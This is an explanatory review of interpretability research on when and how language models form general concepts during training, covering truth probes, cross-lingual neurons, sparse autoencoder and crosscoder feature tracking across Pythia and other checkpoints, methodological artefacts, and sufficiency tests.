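Transfer improved with model size. In the 7-billion-parameter model, activations for number comparisons clustered by superficial properties, such as whether the sentence contained "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false comparisons separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". The 70-billion-parameter model had a common direction for both. All three are finished models, so comparing them doesn't show what happens as one model trains.

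*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* proposes a reason why training would produce a truth direction. False statements tend to occur near other false statements. In a collection of news articles with labelled events, two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore lower its loss by assigning less probability to the next statement being true. Llama-3-8B behaves this way, giving the correct end of a sentence 4.55 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones.

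The study tested the idea with sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are very many possible attributes, knowing which case applies reduces the average loss on the last token by

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

The saving is 0.69 when half of the sequences are true, but only 0.06 when 99% are. So encoding truth helps a model little when falsehoods are rare, which fits the finding that the encoding appeared later when ρ was higher.

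With ρ at 0.99, a one-layer transformer memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 training batches. It then predicted them with near certainty even in false sequences. A linear probe could tell true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, and the change was abrupt. At roughly the same time, the model's confidence on false sequences began to fall.

The network learns roughly opposite lists of numbers for a subject and its correct attribute, so averaging the two nearly cancels them out, while averaging a mismatched pair leaves a large remainder. These remainders point in many directions, so the false sequences surround the true ones and no straight boundary separates the two groups at first. The network then normalises each activation, rescaling it to a fixed length. Suppose, for example, that every activation also contains a constant entry of 1. If the remainder is zero,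 rescaling to length 1 leaves this entry at 1. If the remainder has length 2, the whole activation has length √5, and rescaling shrinks the entry to 0.45. A linear probe can then tell true from false using that entry alone.

Small transformers trained on simple English statements also memorised first and encoded truth later. The evidence for two phases is weaker in Pythia-6.9B, which was trained on ordinary text. For this model, the study measured how often it completed a factual statement correctly, and how well a probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true.

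| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

By step 20,000, the rate of correct completions had reached 75% of its final value, and the AUROC had risen 77% of the way from 0.5 to its final value. According to the study, the two rose almost together because a real model keeps encountering new facts, so memorising and encoding truth overlap. The study also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, so large models may not use the toy model's mechanism.

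These experiments also don't show when the concept of truth begins to carry over between subjects. The small English models were each trained on one relation at a time, such as where people work, and the study left transfer between relations to future work. A rise in AUROC for one kind of statement shows when a probe can detect truth in those statements, which could be well before a probe trained on them works on other kinds.

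### Layers and checkpoints

Transfer can also vary greatly between the layers of a finished model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. The probes from the middle layers transferred well.

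The early-layer probes had therefore learned a direction that separates negated statements as cleanly as affirmative ones, but with the sign reversed. Poulis and colleagues estimated that at layer 7, about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations lay along a direction that reverses under negation, and about 10% along one that does not. At layer 12, both shares were about 33%, and by the middle layers the direction that does not reverse was dominant.

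These are differences between layers of a finished model, so they don't show that early checkpoints resemble early layers. But they do mean that following only one layer through training can mislead. If the general direction became dominant at layer 12 in one checkpoint and at layer 8 in a later one, a researcher measuring only layer 10 would see truth suddenly begin to transfer, even though the earlier checkpoint already had a general direction at layer 12. Computing CCGP for every layer at every checkpoint avoids this mistake.

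### Concepts shared between languages

A change of language is a demanding test because a network could process "house", "casa" and "Haus" separately. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, measured how far multilingual models merge concepts across languages during pretraining. They used checkpoints of BLOOM-560M and BLOOM-7B1, open models with 560 million and about 7 billion parameters. They also trained a model with about 257 million parameters on 16 languages so they could save checkpoints more often.

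The method looks at individual neurons:

1. Choose 200 word senses, such as "earthquake". For each one, collect between 100 and 1,000 English sentences that contain it and 1,000 that do not.
2. Translate the sentences into the other languages by machine.
3. In each language, score every neuron by how well its activation alone picks out the sentences with the concept. The score, average precision, is 1 if all of those sentences rank above all the others.
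4. Take the 500 best neurons for a concept in each language, and count how many of them two languages have in common.

In BLOOM-560M, the overlap between two languages' top 500 neurons was small at step 1,000 and grew during training to about one sixth on average. Two random sets of 500 would overlap far less, since the model has tens of thousands of such neurons. The overlap was concentrated in layers 10 to 17 of 24. Early layers also contained many neurons that detected a concept well, but these differed between languages, probably because they responded to particular words.

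Meanwhile, the language of the text became harder to identify from some layers. At step 1,000, a probe on any layer could identify it with high accuracy. By step 400,000, accuracy had fallen to 57% in the first layer. It was higher over the next few layers, dipped again in the middle of the network and recovered towards the end, where the model has to choose words in a particular language. So one probe's accuracy can fall while other concepts become broader.

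Riemenschneider and Frank then tested the neurons' effect on the model's output. They took the top 500 neurons for a concept in Spanish, held them at values typical of sentences containing that concept, and had BLOOM-560M generate text from an empty prompt. At training step 10,000, the output was mostly Spanish text related to the concept. At step 400,000, it was mostly in English, but still about the concept. Neurons selected using only Spanish sentences had therefore come to represent a concept that the model could express in another language.

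About five sixths of the top neurons still differed between two languages, so the merging was far from complete. That figure may understate the overlap, because two languages could share a direction spread thinly over thousands of neurons without sharing the same top 500. Training a probe in one language and testing it in another would detect such a direction. Riemenschneider and Frank suggest that limited capacity forces the languages to share neurons. Testing that explanation would require models that differ only in capacity, which the study did not train.

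### What a failed transfer means

The answer depends largely on which contexts are tested. In BLOOM-560M, concepts aligned more closely among languages with the Latin alphabet than between those languages and others, so concepts would look broader in a study of Spanish and Portuguese than in one of Spanish and Tamil. Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes trained on simple city statements transferred well at layer 25 to negations and to pairs of statements joined by "and", but did poorly on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Asking the model whether each statement was correct made the truth directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to those found without the question, but it also helped probes trained on arithmetic transfer to facts.

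An average can hide differences in how well probes transfer between contexts. Suppose four contexts form two groups of two, and each probe is 100% accurate in the other context of its own group but 50% accurate in the other group. CCGP is then 67%, the same as if every probe were 67% accurate in every new context. The full grid of results, with one row for each training context and one column for each test context, distinguishes two narrow concepts from one unreliable concept.

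Researchers can start by fitting a new probe in the new context to find out whether the network or the probe caused a failed transfer. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, whereas a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The model therefore encoded truth for the longer lists, at least partly. The first probe may have learned something specific to short lists, because a model can check a list of two without counting, and longer lists make longer sentences.

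We can also train one probe on both contexts together. If it succeeds, some direction works in both, but this doesn't settle whether the concept carries over. In the toy example, two descriptions fit the early checkpoint's four points exactly. The network might have one truth direction, (1, 0), for affirmative sentences and another, (0, 1), for negated ones, which the pooled probe adds together. Or it might have a single truth direction, (1, 1), and a separate association direction, (1, −1), which the affirmative probe combined with truth.

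A third context can help decide between them. If the pooled direction also separates true sentences from false ones there, without retraining, a common truth direction becomes much more likely. Marks and Tegmark found that adding "smaller than" statements to a training set of "larger than" statements improved transfer to datasets that looked nothing like number comparisons. Poulis and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which probes trained on a single task transferred poorly, but probes trained on more than 40 datasets did better. At least some failures of early truth probes were therefore due to narrow training data. The failures on counting could have the same cause, since each of those probes was trained on a single task.

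Even an improvement in transfer during training can mislead. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the angle between two truth directions depends on the relative strength of truth and of features that reverse between the contexts. Suppose that truth always has strength 1 in the activations and association has strength a. The direction is then (1, a) for affirmative sentences and (1, −a) for negated ones, and the parallelism score is

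PS = (1 − a²) / (1 + a²)

If a falls from 1.1 to 0.9 between two checkpoints, the parallelism score rises only from −0.10 to 0.10, but without noise, the affirmative probe's accuracy on negations jumps from 0% to 100%. The truth encoding has not changed, and a probe trained on both kinds of sentence would have worked perfectly at both checkpoints. A sudden jump in CCGP is therefore not enough to show that a network has suddenly acquired a general concept, because a competing feature may only have become slightly weaker.

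## How are individual features followed through training?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels, so researchers can use them to find concepts that nobody thought to probe for and to see when each one appears during training. To establish the timing, they have to decide whether features found at different checkpoints are the same.

The features in an SAE have no natural order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that shuffling the features along with their weights gives an SAE that computes exactly the same thing. So if researchers train one SAE on the network's activations at step 1,000 and another on its activations at step 10,000, feature 412 in the first has no connection with feature 412 in the second. Comparing the features' directions isn't enough to match them either, because directions drift during training,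 as the fixed probes showed.

### Matching separate dictionaries

One solution is to identify a feature by the inputs that activate it. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, did this for seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, language models with 160 and 410 million parameters:

1. Train a separate SAE on each checkpoint, at each of four layers.
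2. Record the strength of every feature on the same 20,000 tokens of text.
3. For every pair of features from consecutive checkpoints, compute the correlation r between their strengths across those tokens.
4. Pair the features one to one so that the sum of the correlations is as high as possible.
5. Accept a pair if r is at least 0.5. Count an unmatched feature at the earlier checkpoint as a death and an unmatched feature at the later one as a birth.

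A chain of accepted pairs is the feature's lineage. The pairing in step 4 looks for the best total, so it doesn't always give a feature its own best match. Say that A and B are features at the earlier checkpoint, and X and Y are features at the later one:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Pairing A with X and B with Y gives a total of 1.0. Pairing A with Y and B with X gives 1.4, so the procedure chooses the second option, and both of its pairs pass the threshold. A's lineage then continues in Y, although X resembles A more closely.

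### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning a single dictionary from several checkpoints at once. Researchers run the same token through every checkpoint c and get an activation h_c from each. The encoder combines these activations into one list of feature strengths:

z = ReLU(Σ_c E_c h_c + b)

Here E_c is a matrix of weights for checkpoint c, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder, which tries to rebuild that checkpoint's activation from the shared strengths:

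ĥ_c = b_c + z₁d₁,c + z₂d₂,c + …

The direction of feature i at checkpoint c is d_i,c. Because the strengths are the same at every checkpoint, feature 412 keeps its identity throughout, while its direction can rotate, lengthen or shrink. Training minimises the loss

L = Σ_c |h_c − ĥ_c|² + λ Σ_c Σ_i z_i |d_i,c|

These are an SAE's usual two penalties, on reconstruction error and on the use of many features. If a feature doesn't help to rebuild the activations at some checkpoint, training can lower the loss by shrinking its direction there almost to zero. The length |d_i,c|, called the decoder norm, therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm is

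RelDec_i = |d_i,2| / (|d_i,1| + |d_i,2|)

A feature with a length of 0.2 in the first checkpoint and 0.6 in the second scores 0.75. A score of 0 means the feature belongs only to the first checkpoint, 0.5 means it is equally strong in both, and 1 means it belongs only to the second.

A feature can be strongly present and still have nothing to do with the task a researcher cares about. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore added a measure based on ablation, the relative indirect effect (RelIE). It uses prompts with one right and one wrong continuation, such as "The farmer", followed by "is" or "are". Let

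m = log p(wrong) − log p(right)

The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is m after ablating it minus m before. If the model gives "is" a probability of 0.6 and "are" a probability of 0.2, m is −1.10. If ablating a feature changes these to 0.5 and 0.25, m rises to −0.69, so the IE is 0.41. RelIE is each checkpoint's share of the total:

RelIE_i,c = |IE_i,c| / Σ_k |IE_i,k|, summed over all checkpoints k

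If the same feature had an IE of 0.05 at an early checkpoint, 0.14 at a middle one and 0.41 at a late one, its RelIE would be (0.08, 0.23, 0.68). Effects a hundred times smaller would give the same three numbers, so a high RelIE doesn't mean a feature matters much. RelIE also ignores the sign of an effect because it uses absolute values. A feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another scores 0.5, just like one that helps equally at both.

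Bayazit and colleagues used dictionaries of 16,384 features, too many to ablate one by one, so they used gradients to estimate each feature's effect. As a check, they ablated the ten features with the largest estimated effects on each task and compared the damage between checkpoints. The differences in damage had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with RelIE in both models they checked, against 0.79 and 0.84 with the relative decoder norm. They chose the ten features using the same estimates, so the check can't find important features that the estimates missed.

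### From word endings to grammatical classes

Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. They chose checkpoints around abrupt changes in the activations or in accuracy on subject–verb agreement. Pythia's accuracy was about 50%, which is chance, after 128 million tokens of training text. It rose to more than 90% after 4 billion tokens, then stayed roughly level up to 286 billion. The table gives the RelIE of some features that mattered for the task.

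| What activates the feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The early features respond to particular words and endings, and the later ones to whole classes of words. Much of the change took place after accuracy had levelled off, so a researcher watching only the agreement score would have missed it. The study's own authors annotated the features, but they described each one without seeing its RelIE, which makes it less likely that they read the expected trend into the features.

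The complete list of annotated features shows a less consistent pattern. Those specific to the last checkpoint include two that detect line breaks and one that the annotators could not interpret. A feature for regular plural nouns in general mattered almost exclusively at 4 billion tokens, while a narrower one, for plural nouns in technical writing, was specific to the last checkpoint. OLMo also had a feature for nouns formed from verbs that mattered only at the earliest of the three checkpoints compared, after 4 billion tokens.

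The crosscoder also rebuilt the later checkpoints less well. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's activations with the reconstructions, the loss rose by 0.03 for the checkpoint at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. They attribute part of this pattern to the early checkpoints' already high loss. Even so, the list of features may be least complete for the fully trained model.

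In BLOOM, some features widened from one language to several. Between 550 million and 6 billion tokens, a feature for the English relative pronoun "that" had a RelIE of 0.44, so it mattered about equally at both checkpoints. A feature for "who", "that" and their equivalents in four other languages scored 1.00, so it mattered only at the later checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues then counted how many of the ten most important features for number agreement each pair of languages shared. The overlap was moderate at 6 billion tokens, fell slightly for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese at 55 billion, and was clearly higher at 341 billion, although accuracy hardly changed between the last two checkpoints. This growth, though not steady, fits the growing overlap that Riemenschneider and Frank found among BLOOM's neurons. The features that Hindi shared with the other languages were mostly for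 punctuation and brackets, so a shared feature does not always represent a shared grammatical concept.

### Features across 32 checkpoints

A crosscoder trained on only two or three checkpoints can't show whether a feature formed gradually or suddenly. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, from its random initial weights to step 143,000, and did the same for Pythia-6.9B. They measured a feature's strength by the norm (length) of its decoder vector. To test this measure, they fitted a linear probe at each checkpoint to predict when a feature would be active. The probe's error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the norm, so features with larger norms tended to be easier to read from the activations.

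Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed before any training, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later steps. Once formed, most of these persisted through more than 60% of the checkpoints, which is close to the maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints came earlier. Before step 1,000, the loss fell mainly because the model was learning how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur.

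A typical feature's direction also changed sharply around step 1,000, becoming almost perpendicular to what it had been, and rotated slowly from then on. A probe fitted at step 500 and kept fixed would therefore have failed within a few hundred steps.

To find out whether broader features form later, Ge and colleagues had a language model rate 100 randomly chosen features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (diverse contexts with a common theme). The rating had a correlation of 0.31 with the step at which the feature peaked. That is a real trend, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. A clearer sequence came from three types of feature that simple rules can identify in Pythia-6.9B:

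- Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000.
- Induction features, which detect that a sequence from earlier in the text is starting again, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.
- Features that are active throughout one specific kind of text appeared over the same later period.

These results are about when different features form. A network could acquire narrow features first and broad ones later without any one concept becoming broader.

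To complete the sentence "The teachers near the desk are", the model has to choose a plural verb although the nearest noun is singular. In Pythia-160M, features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark phrases such as "near the desk" and where they end. The model therefore became able to handle the longer sentence by using these new features alongside the plural ones. Three of the phrase features were each the largest contributor at different points in training.

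### Features that last

Stecher and colleagues asked whether features that persist through training matter more than others that look similar at the end. Their measure of breadth, the containment index, compares the sets of tokens on which two features are active. If T_u is the set for feature u and T_v the set for feature v, then

CI(u, v) = |T_u ∩ T_v| / |T_u|

For example, if u is active on 10 tokens, v on 100, and both on 9, CI(u, v) is 0.9 and CI(v, u) is 0.09. Nearly every token that activates u also activates v, so u is nested inside v. The study also uses the same name for the number of features nested inside a given feature. It calls a feature a root if this number is at least 10 and a leaf if it is 0.

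The study identified 51 persistent features in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. These are roots whose lineage was stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Of the 51, 37 existed by step 1,000, when the model still predicted text badly. After that, the tokens that activated them changed little, but their directions kept changing. When Stecher and colleagues replaced the persistent features' directions in the finished SAEs with those from step 1,000, the model's loss rose by 0.96, slightly more than when they removed the features.

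To measure how important a group of features was, they removed the whole group from all four layers at once and recorded how much the loss rose. They compared the persistent features with two control groups of about the same size: roots from the same layers that had not persisted, and leaves that were active about as often as the persistent features. The table gives each rise with its 95% interval.

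| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent features | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the smaller model, the intervals for persistent and non-persistent roots overlap a good deal, so the difference of 0.33 is uncertain. In the larger model, the persistent features clearly matter more than either control group. Unlike in the smaller model, removing the leaves did more damage than removing the non-persistent roots, so being a root does not by itself make a feature important.

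Splitting the persistent features by what they respond to makes the result much less relevant to concepts. In Pythia-160M, 32 of them had reasonably clear meanings, such as words that open a sentence. Removing all 32 raised the loss by 0.001, which is indistinguishable from zero. The other 19 mostly responded to broken characters, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, and similar noise, and removing them raised the loss by 0.91. Stecher and colleagues argue that their result is not just an effect of how the model splits text into tokens, but by their own figures, nearly all of the measured importance lies in these 19 features.

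One classifier was trained to predict from a feature's activity at step 1,000 whether the feature would persist. Its AUROC was 0.80, but of the 37 features it ranked highest in Pythia-160M, only 4 persisted. Most features do not persist, so a classifier can rank features fairly well overall and still be wrong about most of its top choices.

### Features that move between layers

All of these studies looked for a feature only in the layer where they had first found it. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) searched every layer at every sampled checkpoint. They trained a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, to classify images into 1,000 categories. At each checkpoint and layer, they trained an SAE with 960 features on the activations of a special token that summarises the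 whole image.

The study used two methods to score how closely a feature was matched at another checkpoint and layer. The first applied the original SAE to the new activations and tested whether the feature still ranked the images in the same order. This fails if the network has moved the feature to a new direction. The second looked for the most similar feature in the SAE trained at the new location, which fails if that SAE did not learn the feature. The study used the higher score.

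Features shifted mostly towards earlier layers, and mostly early in training. Where the shift was strongest, it averaged about two and a half of the network's 12 layers. At any checkpoint and layer, at most 4% of features moved more than one layer deeper. The deeper layers settled first. If language models behave the same way, a crosscoder trained on a single layer could record a feature as dead when it has only moved to the previous layer.

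The features also came to correspond more closely to the categories. Järve and colleagues counted a feature as class-specific if it was more than twice as active for one category as for any other. The share of such features rose from 8% after the first pass through the training images to 27% after 100 passes and 33% after 300. A class-specific feature responds to fewer images, but it may respond to the same kind of object in many poses and settings. The study did not use images of the category in unfamiliar settings, which would be needed to measure how broadly such a feature generalises.

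The study's definition of presence is also loose: a feature counts as present wherever its similarity exceeds half of the highest score found away from the starting point. A feature whose best score elsewhere was only 0.1 would count as present wherever it scored more than 0.05, and could still appear to have a long history.

### Which changes could be artefacts?

Two SAEs can learn different features even from identical activations. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. By this standard, training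 a separate SAE on each of two identical checkpoints could make it look as if 58 or 70% of the features had disappeared and as many new ones had appeared.

In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, the overlap was greater for smaller dictionaries and for SAEs trained for longer. Stecher and colleagues trained each SAE on fewer than 300,000 tokens, compared with Paulo and Belrose's 8 billion, which suggests less stable features. However, a correlation of 0.5 between activations may be easier to reach than a cosine of 0.7 between weights. Starting every SAE from the same random weights also makes their features line up better, so a high match rate can be partly due to the shared starting point.

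Differences between SAEs trained with different seeds could also explain why broad features seem to survive longer. Stecher and colleagues report that in Pythia-160M, 43% of the most broadly active quarter of features at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. But Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active features were the ones all their SAEs shared, while the rarest tended to appear in only one. Some narrow features may therefore seem to disappear because the next SAE happened not to learn them. Training several SAEs on the same checkpoint would show how many features of each breadth go missing by chance.

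Matching by correlation can also miss the very change that matters most for depth of generalisation. Take a feature that is simply on or off. At one checkpoint it is active on 1% of tokens, and at the next it is active on those and others, making 4% in all. The correlation between the two is

r = √(0.01 × 0.96 / (0.04 × 0.99)) ≈ 0.49

This is just below the threshold of 0.5, so the procedure would record a death and a birth, even though the feature had only become broader.

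Crosscoders have a similar limitation. In Bayazit and colleagues' version, a feature has the same strength on a given token at every checkpoint, so it can't be active on a few words early in training and on many words later. A concept that widened would have to appear as one feature that fades and a broader one that grows. The move from "-ans" to plural nouns for people could be a change of this kind, or the network could have learned two separate things. Ge and colleagues' version allows for some widening, because it switches a feature off wherever its strength multiplied by its decoder norm is too small. A feature can therefore be active on fewer tokens at checkpoints where its decoder norm is small.

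Even so, Ge and colleagues found cases where the crosscoder had split one concept across time. In their largest dictionary for Pythia-160M, three features all responded to long passages of repeated text, but each did so during a different period of training, appearing and disappearing abruptly. Larger dictionaries contained more such features, although nearly every checkpoint after step 2,000 used only one of them. The model could detect repetition throughout, but a researcher following only one of the three features could have thought it suddenly gained and lost that ability. Ge and colleagues describe such splitting as rare and mostly limited to features that are active very often. They suggest that the split features differ slightly in what activates them, so the concept may have been changing, though much less than the abrupt changes imply.

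An SAE can also stop working properly on a layer. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, while the model's predictions kept improving. The layer's activations had come to vary mainly along a few dozen directions, and later about 13. An SAE that used 32 features per token could no longer divide them up usefully. By the end of training, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction did more harm than replacing them with their average. Training the SAE for longer barely changed the number of active features. The layer did change, but the drop in active features doesn't show that the model lost more than 500 concepts.

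That collapse also affected a main result. Stecher and colleagues report that the share of active features nested under the persistent ones in Pythia-160M rose from 31% at step 1,000 to 64% at the end, and they interpret this as the persistent features organising the rest. But almost all of the jump from 45% to 62% between steps 80,000 and 120,000 came from a fall in the total number of active features, from 3,115 to 2,295. The number of nested features rose only from 1,396 to 1,415. In Pythia-410M, the share rose from 23% to 53%, so some growth seems to be real.

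The measured share of short-lived features also depends on how many early checkpoints the researcher includes. He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to the weights of Pythia-1B's readout and classed 24% of its features as peaking early and then decaying. When they used only checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share fell to 0.02%. This is not necessarily an error, since features that exist only at the very start should drop out of such an analysis. The period of fastest change was much more stable. It fell between steps 512 and 1,600 in 20 of the 21 dictionaries they fitted to Pythia models, and in the adjacent period in the other.

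Finally, training may contribute little to a feature. At step 0, when Pythia-160M's weights were still random, Stecher and colleagues' SAEs already had 3,327 active features, 190 of which were roots, compared with 2,408 active features at the end of training. A random network still produces different activations for different words, so an SAE can find features that detect words, just as a probe on an untrained network can predict parts of speech.

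Clear descriptions of features don't solve this problem. In automated interpretability, a language model describes what activates a feature, and the description is scored by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other text. Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that these scores did not distinguish trained transformers from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues found in 2026 that SAEs with partly random components did about as well as fully trained ones on some standard tests. Paulo and Belrose's results also show that a well-described feature may not appear in a second SAE. The description of one feature, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.87 out of 1, but the feature's cosine similarity with its partner in the second SAE was only 0.10.

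The tracking studies did run controls, though most of them compared overall patterns.

| Study | What it varied | What stayed similar |
|---|---|---|
| Bayazit and colleagues | Three random seeds for each crosscoder | Accuracy of the reconstructions |
| Ge and colleagues | Two other training runs of Pythia-160M, a GPT-2 model, the text used for the crosscoder, and half as many checkpoints | New features forming around step 1,000 |
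| Stecher and colleagues | Random initialisation, and longer SAE training | Number of persistent features, to within 12% across initialisations, and the share of them that formed early |
| Järve and colleagues | A second image dataset with ten broad categories | Movement towards earlier layers |

These controls support claims about populations of features, such as the claim that many form around step 1,000. A claim that one feature formed at a particular step needs a closer check, because a second dictionary might divide the same activations differently. Researchers could train another crosscoder from a new seed, look for the feature's counterpart and compare the two histories. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does the first part of this test. It trains crosscoders from three seeds and counts the features whose directions match with a cosine above 0.7.

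Researchers can also turn the feature back into a labelled concept. If a feature seems to represent plural nouns, for example, they can label new sentences for plurality and fit a probe at each checkpoint. Ge and colleagues fitted similar probes but used the crosscoder's own feature strengths as labels, so they could confirm when a feature was readable but not whether it matched its description. Independent labels would test both, and if they covered several kinds of sentence, a cross-context test could also show whether the concept itself had become broader or the dictionary had only replaced one feature with another.

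## When does the network start to use what it represents?

A probe gets its weights from labelled examples, while a network's readout gets its weights from predicting text, so the two can read the same activation along different directions. Suppose a language model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" or "is", and its last activation has two entries. The first, h₁, is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The second, h₂, has nothing to do with grammar and varies between −0.5 and 0.5. The readout has a list of weights w for each word and scores the word by the dot product of w with the activation. The choice of verb therefore depends on the sign of

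m = h · (w_are − w_is)

If the difference between the two lists of weights is (0, 1), m equals h₂. A probe can read the subject's number perfectly from h₁, but the model picks the right verb only half the time. If further training changes the difference to (1, 1), m becomes h₁ + h₂ and the model always picks the right verb, even though its activations haven't changed.

An intervention can distinguish these two models. Setting h₁ to zero does not change the first model's choices, but it reduces the second model to guessing.

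### Removing an encoding and keeping only that encoding

An encoding is necessary for an output if removing it makes that output worse. It is sufficient if the network still produces the output when researchers remove everything else. A network that adds up two identical copies of a concept still answers correctly after losing one of them, so neither copy is necessary, although either is sufficient. If a network instead judges "Paris is not in France" by combining the association between the two names with the presence of "not", each piece is necessary but neither is sufficient. Removing a whole group of encodings, as Stecher and colleagues did with persistent features, tests whether the group is necessary even if it contains copies.

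He and colleagues ran both tests on the crosscoder they had fitted to Pythia-1B's readout, which rebuilds each word's weights as a sum of features. They took activations from step 1,000 and scored the verbs with the crosscoder's version of the finished model's readout. They used half of a set of 320 agreement prompts to pick the eight features that contributed most to the right verb, then tested the edited readout on the other half.

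| Features left in the readout | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 0.900 |
| All except the chosen eight | 0.487 |
| Only the chosen eight | 0.938 |
| All except a matched set of random features | 0.931 |

The eight features are necessary and sufficient in this calculation, and the last row shows that removing arbitrarily chosen features does no harm. But both halves of the prompts use the same two verbs, so the features may not matter for other verbs. The calculation also combines early activations with a late readout, so it doesn't show how the model chose its verbs at step 1,000.

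### Masks that preserve the predictions

Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, tested sufficiency at eight checkpoints in each of seven models. Four of the models predict the next word: three sizes of Pythia, and OLMo-1B. The other three, two EuroBERT models and the French ModernCamemBERT, fill in missing words. The test has four steps:

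1. Record the output of one block of the network and decompose it, so that each activation is approximately a weighted sum of components. The number of components, called the candidate budget, is about half the number of entries in the activation.
2. Give each component a mask value between 0 (drop it) and 1 (keep it). Adjust these values to minimise a loss plus 0.001 times their sum, so that keeping a component has a cost.
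3. On new texts, replace the original activation with the masked sum and run the rest of the network.
4. Compare the new predictions with the original ones.

The study calls the components "concepts", but they come from standard mathematical decompositions and need not match anything a person would name. It used four such decompositions at six layers of each model.

The loss in step 2 determines what the mask has to preserve. For one set of masks, it was the error in reconstructing the activation. For another, it was the change in the network's predictions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

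KL = Σ p log(p / q), summed over all words

Here p is the original probability of a word and q is its probability after the replacement. A third set had to preserve the predictions that could be produced by sending the activation through a trained linear map straight to the readout, which is close to what a probe measures. The table gives the medians across the seven models.

| What the mask had to preserve | Share of the budget kept | Reconstruction error | Change in predictions | Drop in accuracy |
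|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 73.0% | 0.215 | 0.009 | 0.37 points |
| Predictions from the linear map | 83.4% | 0.270 | 0.014 | 0.47 points |
| The network's own predictions | 6.6% | 0.959 | 0.020 | 0.80 points |

A reconstruction error of 0 is perfect, and an error of 1 is no better than always using the average activation. The change in predictions is the KL divergence divided by the model's original loss, so for a model with a loss of 3, a value of 0.020 means a divergence of 0.06. The masks chosen for the network's own predictions therefore discarded almost all the variation in the activations but hardly changed the predictions.

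This is possible because the rest of the network responds strongly to some changes in an activation and barely at all to others. For a small error e, the change in predictions is approximately

KL ≈ ½ s |e|²

where s is the sensitivity of the predictions to a change in the direction of e. Suppose s is 1 for the first entry of an activation and 0.001 for the second. An error of (0.5, 0) has a squared length of 0.25 and changes the predictions by 0.125. An error of (0, 3) has a squared length of 9 but changes them by only 0.0045. A mask chosen for reconstruction would avoid the second error, whereas one chosen for predictions would accept it.

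Bernas and colleagues offer this as an interpretation, but they did not measure the sensitivities directly. The formula also holds only for small errors, and discarding most of an activation's variation introduces a large one.

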